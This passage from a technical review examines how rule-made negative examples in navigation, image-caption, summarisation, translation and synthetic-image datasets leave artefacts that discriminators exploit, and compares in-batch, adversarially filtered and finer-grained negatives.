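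Some independent evidence suggests that shuffled paths are useful negatives. *Airbert* (2021) describes a later navigation model pretrained on material from similar indoor settings. Adding two shuffled paths per example improved the model's performance in new houses by 2.7 points. Other hard negatives and a keyword-highlighting method each improved it by 2.1 to 2.3 points and required extra language-processing tools or models.

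### Predicting the next scene

In the follow-up, Huang and colleagues gave the discriminator a second task. At each location $t$, it had to identify the view one or two steps ahead from a set $F$ containing the correct view and decoys taken from negative paths. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(v_{t+k}, h_t)}{\sum_{v_j \in F} f(v_j, h_t)}\right], \qquad f(v, h_t) = \exp\!\big(v^{\top} W_k h_t\big)$$

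where $h_t$ summarises the path so far, $v_{t+k}$ represents the correct view $k$ steps ahead, and $W_k$ is a matrix that the model learns. The loss is low when the correct view gets a much higher value than the decoys. Huang and colleagues gave this task and the original matching task equal weight, and again tested the model on shuffles and random walks.

| Training task | AUC in familiar houses | AUC in new houses |
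| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching instructions to paths | 82.6% | 72.0% |
| Predicting the next scene | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Both | 84.0% | 79.2% |

The 7-point gain in new houses is larger than the gain from the curriculum, and the follow-up does not report combining the two. The first row also shows that easy negatives were not the only problem, because even with all three kinds of negative in training, the model scored more than 10 points lower in new houses than in familiar ones. The next-scene task reduced that gap to about 5 points.

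It is less clear that the extra task made the model better at judging whether an instruction describes a path. Shuffles and random walks also come from fixed rules, which can leave traces in the path itself. A shuffled path may jump between locations that aren't next to each other. R2R's real paths are the shortest routes between their endpoints, while a random walk can wander or double back. A model could use such traces to reject a path without using the instruction, and learning which view normally comes next would help it spot them.

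The next-scene model's 62.1% somewhat supports this concern, because the loss for that task uses the path and not the instruction. But if the traces were easy to learn, a model trained only on shuffles and walks should have done very well on a test of shuffles and walks, and it probably got only 66.0%. The extra task may have made the traces easier to detect or given the model a better general representation of indoor scenes.

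Results from navigation agents suggest that at least part of the benefit was general. Huang and colleagues initialized an agent with the trained encoders and measured how often it succeeded in new houses. Without these encoders, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 44.8% with encoders from the matching task and to 46.1% with encoders trained on both tasks. It fell to 33.7% with encoders trained only to predict the next scene, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of any training connecting language to images.

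Detecting incoherent paths is of little use for filtering, though, because the speaker generated its instructions for coherent paths through real houses, so the mistakes are in the text. Huang and colleagues never trained their discriminator on flawed instructions, and Zhao and colleagues pointed out that altering only the paths may not teach a model to recognise a good path with a poor instruction. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same architecture on rule-made errors in both paths and instructions, it reached AUCs of 73% to 89% on those errors, but only 52% to 53% on a test based on human judgements.

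## Do discriminators learn similar shortcuts in other fields?

Developers make negatives by rule in many fields besides navigation. The resulting discriminators often do well on rule-made errors but much worse on real ones, as Zhao and colleagues' did. That pattern alone doesn't prove that a discriminator learned a shortcut, since the real errors may be unfamiliar. Stronger evidence would show both that the negatives contain a trace of the rule and that a model trained on them depends on that trace. Studies of benchmarks, which are public test sets, usually show only the first, because the models they test may never have trained on such negatives.

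### Captions that read oddly

The clearest example comes from image captions. CLIP models score how well a text fits an image, and several benchmarks test whether they can detect small errors in a caption, such as the wrong colour for an object. Each item has an image, its real caption and one or more altered ones, and the model must score the real caption highest. Simple rules generate the altered captions, for example by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the whole sentence or inserting "not".

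The rules used to generate false captions often produce odd English. Published examples include "The grass is eating the horse" and "Books the looking at people are", which anyone can reject without seeing the image. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem with two models that read only the captions: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a model that judges grammar. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP tested.

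| Benchmark and task | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREPE, replaced words | 44% | 28% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 71% | 33% |
| CREPE, negation | 66% | 31% |
| ARO, relations | 62% | 54% |
| ARO, attributes | 83% | 63% |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 74% | 45% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30K captions) | 76% | 52% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82% | 88% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74% | 70% |
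| VL-CheckList, relations | 86% | 77% |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some tasks offer more than two captions. The table also doesn't show that CLIP uses the oddities. Its scores would probably be higher if it did. CLIP was trained on ordinary images and captions, which did little to reward recognizing scrambled captions. Training on scrambled captions does reward this, and Hsieh and colleagues also tested models trained that way.

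They first built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, without the oddities. ChatGPT wrote the altered captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and the researchers removed any that fit the image. They then used the two text-only models to balance the set. For every item they kept in which the real caption scored higher on plausibility and grammar, they kept another in which the altered caption scored higher by about the same amount. On the remaining 7,512 items, both text-only models score about 50%, which is chance.

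Next they trained CLIP on a standard set of captioned photographs, once with rule-generated negatives and once without. The table compares the two versions on new rule-generated captions and on SugarCrepe.

| Negatives added in training | Rule-made test, without them | Rule-made test, with them | SugarCrepe, without them | SugarCrepe, with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced words | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
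| Swapped words | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Inserted "no" or "not" | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

In every row except the last, the test captions have the same kind of change as the training captions. SugarCrepe has no negated captions, so the last row uses SugarCrepe captions with an added object or attribute.

The gains were 17 to 38 points on the rule-made tests and at most 5.4 on SugarCrepe. The version trained without negatives did better on SugarCrepe than on the rule-made captions in every comparison, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the smaller gains. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit the artefacts. The negation result fits this conclusion particularly well. Training on negated captions gave almost perfect scores on other negated captions but changed accuracy on replaced and swapped words by about 0.2 points or less. The model had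 probably learned to treat "no" and "not" as signs of a negative. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because those words reveal which caption is wrong.

Training on replaced words also raised accuracy on rule-made swaps by 21 points, but on SugarCrepe's swaps by only 4. The difference would make sense if the model had learned to recognise odd English in general. However, a different CLIP model trained from scratch gained only about 7 points on rule-made swaps, so this habit may depend on the model's earlier training.

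The small gains on SugarCrepe may still be real. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) found similar gains on SCoDA, a newer benchmark that they balanced using three text-only models. Each negative replaces one object, attribute or relation, and they discarded replacements that made the sentence noticeably less probable under a language model. The text-only models score 48% to 50% on the balanced set, while people score about 94%.

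SCoDA tests each detail in a short caption of its own and again within a full caption. On the short captions, CLIP scored 69.5%, and two versions trained with hard negatives, NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, scored 72.8% and 72.6%. From short to full captions, CLIP lost about 2.3% of its accuracy and CE-CLIP lost 3.7%. Hard-negative training had therefore made CE-CLIP better at recognising individual details but somewhat more sensitive to caption length. FSC-CLIP, also trained with hard negatives but with a different objective, improved less on the short captions and lost only about 1.2%.

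Balancing a test set removes only the traces that the chosen text-only models can detect. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility and grammar may not cover everything a model could exploit.

### Summaries with altered facts

Models that summarise news articles sometimes get the facts wrong. One summary gave a disabled man the name of his mother, whom the police had arrested for leaving him in the woods. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues trained a classifier called FactCC to catch such errors (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, 2019). They used single sentences from news articles, and machine paraphrases of them, as positives. They made the negatives by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by negating a verb. This gave them about a million training examples without human labelling.

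Some of the negatives are as odd as the altered captions. One rule turned "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife", and another replaced a football coach's name with "Bordeaux". The positives may also allow a shortcut. Unless paraphrased, a positive is nearly a copy of a sentence in the article, while a negative usually differs from one by a word or two. A classifier could find the matching sentence and check for a changed word, without working out what the whole article supports. However, Kryściński and colleagues randomly repeated or deleted words in the training examples, which makes exact copying a less reliable sign of a positive.

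FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect sentences, so guessing gives 50%.) The same type of model scored only 52% when trained on existing datasets for logical inference or fact checking, so rule-made negatives worked much better than the alternatives tested. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce by rule.

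Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared accuracy on rule-made and real errors. They applied FactCC's rules to two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum's one-sentence summaries reword the article much more freely than CNN/DailyMail's summaries do. They also tried a second kind of negative, for which a paraphrasing model rewrote a correct summary and they kept its tenth-best attempt, which they assumed probably contained an error. The table shows the accuracy of one type of classifier on new negatives of the kind it trained on and on real errors by summarisers.

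| Training negatives | CNN/DailyMail, same kind | CNN/DailyMail, real errors | XSum, same kind | XSum, real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC's rules | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |

On XSum, the classifiers had near-perfect accuracy on synthetic errors but near-chance accuracy on real ones. The experiment doesn't identify which cue they used, and the gap has a simpler explanation than a shortcut. Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors by hand and found that 60% of those in the XSum summaries introduced information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's name and number swaps reuse material from the article, so a classifier can't learn much about invented facts from them. On CNN/DailyMail, the errors mostly came from compressing or merging sentences. A classifier without any shortcut could also have failed on these outputs,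 because they resembled neither the positives nor the negatives.

The second row shows that machine-made negatives don't solve the problem if their errors differ from those in the output being filtered. Training on real errors can have the same limitation. The best classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 78.7% accuracy on XSum but only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail. Within XSum, the source of the errors mattered much less. Leaving out all the training examples from the summariser under test changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

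Later checkers mostly train on claims written by language models. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several. MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples produced with Llama 3.1 405B, and FactCG's training claims require combining several facts from a document. The paper's own checker, also called FaithLens, uses FactCG's data. Si, Wang and colleagues were concerned that earlier training sets contained too many simple examples. They removed examples that had doubtful labels, had unhelpful explanations or were useful for only a narrow range of cases, which reduced the set from 52,000 to 28,000. On 12 tests, FaithLens averaged 86.4 on a 100-point accuracy measure (macro-F1), compared with 81.2 without the filtering and 80.7 for MiniCheck. GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 86.1.

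Performance on real errors remains uneven. According to *HalluGuard* (2025), MiniCheck has an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% across 11 sets of human-labelled claims, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 65.5% on the CNN/DailyMail set. The 65.5% isn't directly comparable with FactCC's 74%, because the test sets differ. Belikova and Rykov argue in *Mycelium* (2026) that such a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, because how a benchmark is built determines which errors it contains and which clues are available.

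False answers written by a language model can also differ from correct ones in superficial ways. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. A simple measure of word similarity between the two answers reached an AUC of 98%, compared with about 50% on two benchmarks where a model had answered freely. This is evidence only about the benchmark, because the measure requires the correct answer, which a filter wouldn't normally have.

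Two recent experiments are more encouraging. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on scientific peer reviews into which a language model had inserted false statements. Performance barely changed when different language models inserted the errors, which suggests that the detector wasn't relying on patterns specific to one model. Among 1,161 real reviews, it flagged all 20 that contained genuine errors, but also 22.1% of the sound ones (about 250), so only about 7% of the flagged reviews had an error. That might be acceptable for filtering data, where losing a fifth of the good examples can do little harm, but not for accusing reviewers of mistakes.

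The other experiment is from image restoration, in which a model reconstructs a clean image from a degraded one and may add false details. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector only on synthetic errors of this kind. The detector's AUC was 91% on synthetic errors that contradicted the degraded image and 77% on those consistent with it. Its AUC on real errors was 73%, close to the result for the harder synthetic errors.

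### Misaligned translations

Translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Much of it comes from web pages, where software often pairs the wrong sentences, so developers use classifiers to remove bad pairs. One such classifier, Bicleaner, originally combined handwritten rules with decision trees. *There's no Data Like Better Data* (2023) describes its successor, Bicleaner AI, which uses a multilingual neural network. It scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how likely the two sentences are to be translations of each other. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) added models for nine more language pairs, for a total of 45.

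The negatives for filters of this type are made from real translations. *NICT's Corpus Filtering Systems for the WMT18 Parallel Corpus Filtering Task* (2018) used equal numbers of three kinds: sentences paired with the translation of an adjacent sentence, pairs with some words replaced by random ones, and pairs with the words of a sentence shuffled. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier was 78.9% accurate on new examples.

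Two of these three rules damage a sentence in ways that are visible without its translation. A program that judged only fluency could catch every sentence with shuffled or random words and miss every wrongly paired one. It would then be right on all the positives and two-thirds of the negatives, for an accuracy of 83%, which is higher than the real classifier's 78.9%. The classifier's score is therefore weak evidence that it checked whether the sentences matched, though it may have done so.

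The wrongly paired sentences are better negatives. Both sentences are fluent, and neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and some names, so the classifier can't reject the pair on topic alone. They also resemble a mistake that alignment software makes. *The ARIEL-CMU Systems for LoReHLT18* (2019) used only this kind, swapping neighbouring sentences in clean parallel text, which was the Bible for one language and film subtitles for another. The filters reduced the two training sets from 327,000 to 296,000 sentences and from 434,000 to 336,000. Misaligned neighbours would be less suitable for filtering the output of a translation model, which is more likely to mistranslate part of a sentence than to translate the wrong one.

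*Separating Grains from the Chaff* (2022) trained a filter for African-language translation data, using positives from a high-quality parallel dataset. The negatives were the pairs in a large automatically aligned collection that LASER, an existing similarity measure, had scored lowest. These bad pairs were found in the collection rather than made by altering sentences, so they contain no traces of an alteration rule. But the positives and negatives come from different collections, and a classifier could tell them apart by any difference in subject or style. It could also learn to reproduce LASER's scoring, including its errors.

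The argument that translation filters learn shortcuts therefore depends mainly on how developers make the negatives. It is plausible, but much weaker than the evidence from captions, where researchers trained models and then tested them without the oddities.

### Real and generated images

Detectors for generated images usually train on real photographs and the outputs of image generators. The two classes can differ in ways unrelated to how generated images look, even though no rule alters the negatives. For instance, if the photographs are compressed JPEGs of many sizes and the generated images are uncompressed squares, a detector could separate them by compression or size alone.

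The software that creates an image can also leave marks in it. Early detectors looked for unusual frequency patterns and for signs of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a coarse image. According to a review, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), these cues often reflected one way of producing images, so a detector could recognise that process better than synthetic images in general. Newer detectors use broader visual features and work across more generators, but the review warns that they may only replace one shortcut with another if the content or style of the training images predicts the label.

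In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, classifiers distinguished real photographs from the outputs of two strong image generators with 97% to 99.95% accuracy. The researchers had resized the photographs to match the generated images, which removed size as a cue but could have left traces of earlier compression. One of the generators, StyleGAN-XL, is a GAN that had already been trained against a discriminator. According to the paper, a new classifier could still detect its outputs because it trained on a fixed set of them, while the original discriminator had to adapt to a generator that kept changing.

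A classifier may recognise where an image comes from without being able to judge its quality. The paper also compared the smallest and largest models in one family of generators, EDM2, whose images differ in visual quality. When the classifier was given only one frequency band at a time, its accuracy was between 50% and 59%. The test doesn't cover complete images, but it suggests that the frequency patterns of a generator family may reveal little about which of its images are better. This is a problem for a filter because, if a shared mark makes nearly every generated image score close to zero, their ranking may depend on how strong the mark is.

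Whether a classifier finds such marks also depends on its earlier training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, classifiers trained from scratch were only 53% to 57% accurate at separating real images from generated ones. Classifiers first trained to recognise larger photographs reached 89% to 99.96%. A near-chance result from one weak model is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains no shortcuts. Caption benchmarks balanced with a few text-only models may likewise still contain shortcuts that those models missed.

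Matching the two classes is one way to remove differences in content. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) analyses SynthCLIC, a training set that pairs real photographs with images that generators made from the photographs' captions. The matched images have roughly the same subject but differ in style. The generated images had more blurred, streaked backgrounds and cleaner low-light areas than the photographs, and looked less like instant film or documentary photography. The largest of these shifts was about one standard deviation.

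The paper also compared a detector trained on this matched set with one trained on CNNSpot, an older dataset. The CNNSpot detector relied more on signs of image processing, while the matched-set detector relied more on photographic and optical qualities. The similarity between their decision rules was −0.21, on a scale where 1 means the same rule and 0 means unrelated rules. The matched-set detector transferred worst to data made up mostly of GAN images. Matching had removed one kind of difference between real and generated images, so the detector learned the differences that remained, which were not the ones it needed for an unfamiliar type of generator.

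### Traces in data and shortcuts in models

The four fields differ in how directly researchers have tested for a shortcut.

| Field | Source of the negatives | Possible shortcut | Evidence from trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions | Words replaced, swapped, shuffled or negated | Odd English, or the word "not" | Large gains on rule-made captions, small ones on SugarCrepe |
| Summaries | Names, numbers, pronouns or verbs altered | Odd wording, or a near-copy in the article | Much lower accuracy on real errors, but the cue is unknown |
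| Translations | Wrong neighbours, random or shuffled words | Poor fluency | 78.9% accuracy on similar negatives, but the cue is unknown |
| Images | Outputs of image generators | Marks of one production process, or style | Detectors from two datasets use different cues |

A classifier for captions, summaries or translations may never compare the two parts of an example, which is a problem. A synthetic-image detector has only the image to judge. A mark left by image-generating software is a legitimate clue that an image is synthetic, provided that the mark also appears in images from other generators. It becomes a shortcut when a developer uses the detector as a quality filter, because every candidate is synthetic and the developer wants to find the good ones.

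The fields also differ in how closely the negatives resemble real errors. The match may be best in translation, since wrongly paired neighbours occur naturally in web data. It is among the worst for XSum summaries, where classifiers trained on synthetic errors performed close to chance. The altered paths in Huang and colleagues' navigation data are a similarly poor match for the speaker's errors.

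## Which negatives teach a discriminator the intended match?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained 16 versions of their navigation discriminator with different negatives, losses and other components. They tested each version on errors generated by rules and on instructions that people had tried to follow.

Three of their rules alter the instruction and three alter the path:

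- A direction swap replaces a word such as "right" with another from the same small set, such as "left".
- An entity swap exchanges two things that the instruction mentions, such as the bedroom and the bathroom.
- A phrase swap deletes or repeats part of a sentence, or shuffles every sentence except the last.
- A viewpoint swap replaces one location on the path with a nearby one.
- A random walk keeps the first or last two locations and picks a new route for the rest.
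- A path reversal runs the path backwards.

The human-labelled test had 1,700 instructions for 340 new paths in familiar houses. Each path had three human instructions from R2R and one from each of two speaker models. A speaker model's instruction counted as good if two of the three people who tried it reached the goal. All the R2R instructions counted as good without being tried.

### Adding in-batch negatives

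The basic version learned from individual pairs with cross-entropy loss, about half of them real and half altered. It reached AUCs of 83% to 95% on new examples of the six errors, but only 57.6% on the human-labelled test.

Zhao and colleagues then added a contrastive loss, which uses in-batch negatives. Their model turns each instruction and each path into a separate vector, so it can cheaply score every instruction in a batch against every path. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of instruction $i$ with path $j$, the loss for a real pair $i$ is

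$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how much the highest-scoring wrong paths dominate the loss. A second term reverses the roles, so the model must also find the right instruction for each path. A batch of 32 real pairs contains 992 mismatches, and none of them requires any editing.

The table gives the AUCs of four versions.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and contrastive | Best version | Best version without rule-made negatives |
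| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-labelled | 57.6% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Direction swap | 89.5% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 71.1% |
| Entity swap | 88.4% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 71.0% |
| Phrase swap | 83.4% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Viewpoint swap | 95.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% | 65.3% |
| Random walk | 94.1% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 84.9% |
| Path reversal | 87.8% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 90.2% |

The contrastive loss added 10 points on the human-labelled test, but five of the six rule-made scores fell. Anyone choosing between the first two versions by their rule-made scores would have picked the one that did worse on the human-labelled test.

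The best version also replaces cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already classifies confidently. It uses pretrained word representations and adds paraphrases of the human instructions as positives. The paraphrases raised the human-labelled AUC by 3.9 points, about as much as all six kinds of rule-made negative together (4.0 points). In new houses, the rule-made negatives raised the AUC by a similar amount, from 69.1% to 73.5%.

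In-batch negatives probably account for only part of the 12-point difference between the 57.6% in the first column and the 69.7% in the last. The last version also includes the paraphrases and word representations, which together added about 5 points.

The human-labelled test also has a weakness, because speaker models wrote every bad instruction while people wrote about three quarters of the good ones. A program that could only tell machine-written text from human text would have an AUC of about 88% without looking at a photograph. Zhao and colleagues' model never trained on speaker output, so it couldn't learn this cue directly, but some of its improvement may still reflect differences in style. On speaker instructions alone, its scores predicted human success only weakly. Some of the labels must also be wrong, since people following newly collected human instructions reached the goal in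 only 75% of attempts.

### Easy but hard to exploit

In-batch negatives are very easy. If the batches mix houses, the wrong path usually runs through a different building, whereas Huang and colleagues took their substituted paths from the same building. So it seems odd that in-batch negatives helped more than errors designed to be subtle.

This is probably because an easy negative isn't necessarily exploitable. A negative is exploitable if the model can reject it without comparing the instruction with the path. For example, an entity swap can make the instruction sound odd, and a random walk can produce a route that no one would take. But an in-batch negative pairs a real instruction with a real path, each of which also appears in a correct pair. Neither one alone predicts the label, so the model has to compare them.

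The model could still make a shallow comparison, such as checking only the ends of the path, but this works less well with more negatives. Suppose one random path in 100 fits a given instruction at both ends. A model that judges one mismatch at a time can reject 99% of mismatches by checking the ends. If it has to pick the right path out of 32, there is a 27% chance that at least one wrong path also fits at both ends. With 256 paths the chance is 92%, and the model has to use the middle of the path to reduce its loss.

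But in-batch negatives rarely differ from the truth in just one detail, which limits what a discriminator can learn from them. Without rule-made negatives, the best version still detected reversed paths with an AUC of 90% and random walks with 85%, even though it had never trained on either. Its AUC on the other four errors was only 65% to 71%.

### Skill on one error rarely carries over

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions on in-batch negatives plus negatives made by only one rule. The middle columns show the AUC on that rule's errors, first for the version trained without rule-made negatives and then for the version trained with that rule's negatives.

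| Rule used in training | Same error, without the rule | Same error, with the rule | Human-labelled test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 69.7% |
| Direction swap | 71.1% | 89.0% | 68.9% |
| Entity swap | 71.0% | 92.7% | 68.5% |
| Phrase swap | 70.8% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Viewpoint swap | 65.3% | 94.6% | 72.1% |
| Random walk | 84.9% | 95.1% | 70.9% |
| Path reversal | 90.2% | 91.9% | 69.7% |

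Training on entity swaps raised the AUC on new entity swaps by 22 points but lowered it by 1 on the human-labelled test. It changed the AUC on each of the other five rules by less than a point. The only substantial transfer was between viewpoint swaps and random walks, which both insert new locations into a real route. Training on random walks raised the AUC on viewpoint swaps from 65% to 82%, and training on viewpoint swaps raised it on random walks from 85% to 95%. Training on any of the other rules changed the AUC on a different rule by at most 1.7 points.

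The three instruction rules together gave 70.4% on the human-labelled test, the three path rules 69.4%, and all six 73.7%. It isn't clear why both groups were necessary, or why the three path rules did worse than viewpoint swaps alone. Zhao and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for these scores, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

Recent work on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, also found that much of the benefit was specific to the kinds of error used in training. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three small open models on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were hard negatives. The models' accuracy on the spatial questions of a separate benchmark rose by 3, 23 and 6 points. When the training set had no spatial questions, the gains were 0, 3 and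 2 points. But the model that gained 23 points had learned more than which words to favour, since about two thirds of its gain remained on relation words that had appeared in training only as wrong options.

### When a negative isn't wrong

A rule can also damage an instruction without making it useless. The earlier example was "Leave the bedroom, walk past the piano and then the stairs, and stop in the kitchen." If a phrase swap deletes "and then the stairs", most people would still find the kitchen, but the instruction is labeled bad in the training data.

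Such false negatives seem to be common. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people still reached the goal in 51% to 63% of attempts with altered instructions. Under the rule for labelling speaker output, roughly half or more of these instructions would therefore have counted as good, but the model was trained to reject them.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the filter. *Less is More* (2021), which analyses errors in generated navigation instructions, notes that people can often cope with a minor flaw in the description of a landmark, such as a blue towel described as a blue napkin. It found that errors about the path were harder to recover from. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, exchanging landmarks did more harm than changing directions, but naming a bathroom instead of a bedroom is not a minor flaw. A filter should reject the napkin description if the text must be accurate,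 but could keep it if people only need to arrive.

Language models produce false negatives too. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024) used a model to replace phrases in image descriptions with invented ones. The researchers checked 50 samples and found that 66% of the new phrases were the intended kind of error, plausible in context but false of the image. Some of the others still matched the image.

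In-batch negatives are safer, but some can still be correct matches. With paraphrases included, Zhao and colleagues had 110,601 instructions for 4,675 paths, or about 24 per path. If pairs are drawn at random, about one in ten batches of 32 will contain two instructions for the same path, and the contrastive loss will count each instruction as a mismatch for the other's copy of the path. This is a small problem when each batch has 992 mismatched pairs, and a developer can prevent it by never putting the same path in a batch twice.

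### Finer changes

If random mismatches teach only coarse distinctions, one remedy is to change less of each example. *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization* (Song, Gianni and colleagues, 2024) does this by replacing a few of the views along a real path. A search procedure tries several choices of which views to replace and keeps those that give the current model the highest loss. The model then trains on these negatives along with coarser ones.

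They tested this on a model that picks the best of several candidate paths, using part of the training data. The model's success rate in new houses was 51.4% without the finer negatives and 56.5% with them. Choosing the views at random gave 50.1%, so the search seems to matter. On the full dataset, the finer negatives raised the success rate by only 1 point, from 66.7% to 67.7%. The search also requires extra passes through the model for every batch.

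The source of the replacement views also mattered. With a shorter search, views from a different room gave 52.4% and views from the same room 51.0%, slightly below the baseline. Song and colleagues suggest that same-room negatives are too similar to the real path to be informative. Some may also be false negatives, since another view of the same kitchen can still match "stop in the kitchen".

A wrong word from the same house is less likely to cause that problem. A different team, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2024), in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, trained a detector to find wrong phrases in a speaker's instructions. In one version, the rooms and objects they inserted came from the same environment as the path. On real speaker errors, this version had an F1 score of 69.1, compared with 66.5 for their standard method, which picks a random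 room and exchanges objects within the instruction. (F1 combines how many errors a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and random guessing scored 43.8.)

A negative also has to be hard to tell from the correct match in the medium the discriminator needs to check. *Semantic Hardness Is Not Visual Hardness* (2026) makes this point about sign language. The wrong words a language model generates are close in meaning to the right one, but their signs often look quite different. Negatives chosen for visual similarity gave better results on fine distinctions.

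Introducing hard negatives too early can interfere with more basic learning. *PolyGen* (2026), which trains vision-language models on synthetic data, reports a 7% improvement on standard tasks from introducing them later in training. This fits Huang and colleagues' result with easy negatives first. The delay leaves less time to learn fine distinctions, so *PolyGen* compensates with a stricter loss once the hard negatives are introduced.

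Another option is to make the labels finer instead of the negatives. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* cuts each path into segments, generates an instruction for each and joins the instructions together. The result records which words belong to which part of the path. A generator still writes the segment instructions, though, so they can be wrong.

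### Using the generator's mistakes

Negatives from the system that the discriminator will judge contain that system's actual errors, while negatives made by rules or searches are only guesses at them. Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) used such negatives in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*. An existing navigation agent proposed several paths for each instruction, and their model learned to pick, from four of them, the one that reached the goal. The label depends on where a path ends, so an agent's path that reaches the goal counts as a positive. This avoids the false negatives that arise when all of a generator's outputs are labelled negative.

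Their model's success rate was 4.6 points higher than strong earlier models', but it had also trained on millions of captioned web images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. A model trained this way may also do worse on paths from a different agent. The negatives go out of date whenever the generator changes, a particular concern when the discriminator's score is also used to train the generator.

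There is no equally simple way to tell which generated instructions are good, so Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023) used navigation agents in *Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation*. They added a speaker's instruction to the positives if at least 80% of a group of agents reached the goal with it. They then made negatives by applying their rules to both these instructions and human ones. The speaker's style appears in both classes as a result, so a discriminator can't use it to predict the label. This seems too useful to leave out of any filter for synthetic data, but they didn't test how much it contributed.

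The full detector had an F1 of 44.9 on 632 words from real speaker instructions, compared with 29.5 for a simple check of the probability the speaker assigned to each word. It was better at finding wrong directions (48.1) than wrong rooms or objects (about 39), although it had trained on rule-made examples of all three. Using a contrastive loss instead of ordinary classification added 4.9 points.

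Asking a language model to write mistakes on purpose is cheaper than collecting real ones. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024) trains a detector on such mistakes, but acknowledges that they may differ from the ones that systems make unintentionally.

### Removing negatives that are too easy

Adversarial filtering starts with a large pool of negatives and keeps the ones that fool a classifier. *SWAG* (2018) introduced it for a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. Each real ending had a pool of 1,023 false ones, and the procedure selected nine:

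1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier to tell real endings from the false ones currently in use.
3. In the test portion, find false endings that the classifier scores below the real one.
4. Replace up to two of these per question with endings from the pool that score higher, then repeat with a new split.

The procedure aims to remove patterns of style, such as length or favourite words, without listing them in advance. But an ending may also fool the classifier because it is reasonable, so the procedure tends to collect false negatives. For the successor, *HellaSwag* (2019), people removed false endings that seemed realistic.

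*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) warns that the process can also leave a cue to which text is machine-made. It studies AFLite, a method first used to build the Winogrande dataset. AFLite removes examples that show such artefacts from an existing dataset instead of searching for replacements. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) cites evidence that models trained on the remaining data generalise better to other datasets, but questions whether filtered sets make fair tests.

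The negatives left to train a discriminator depend heavily on the filtering classifier's input. A classifier given both the instruction and the path will remove random mismatches first, and those were the most useful negatives in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. If it is given only the instruction, it will remove negatives with odd wording and keep the random mismatches. Gandhi and colleagues do something similar when they discard false captions to which a language model, without access to the image, assigns low probability. An instruction-only filter removes exploitable negatives without removing all the easy ones, but it can't detect traces in the path, which would need a separate path-only filter.

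### Rewordings that stay correct

If every edit in the training data makes an example wrong, the model can learn to treat any sign of editing as an error, even when the negatives are perfectly fluent. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* with hard positives, small edits that keep a caption correct. For a photograph of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive.

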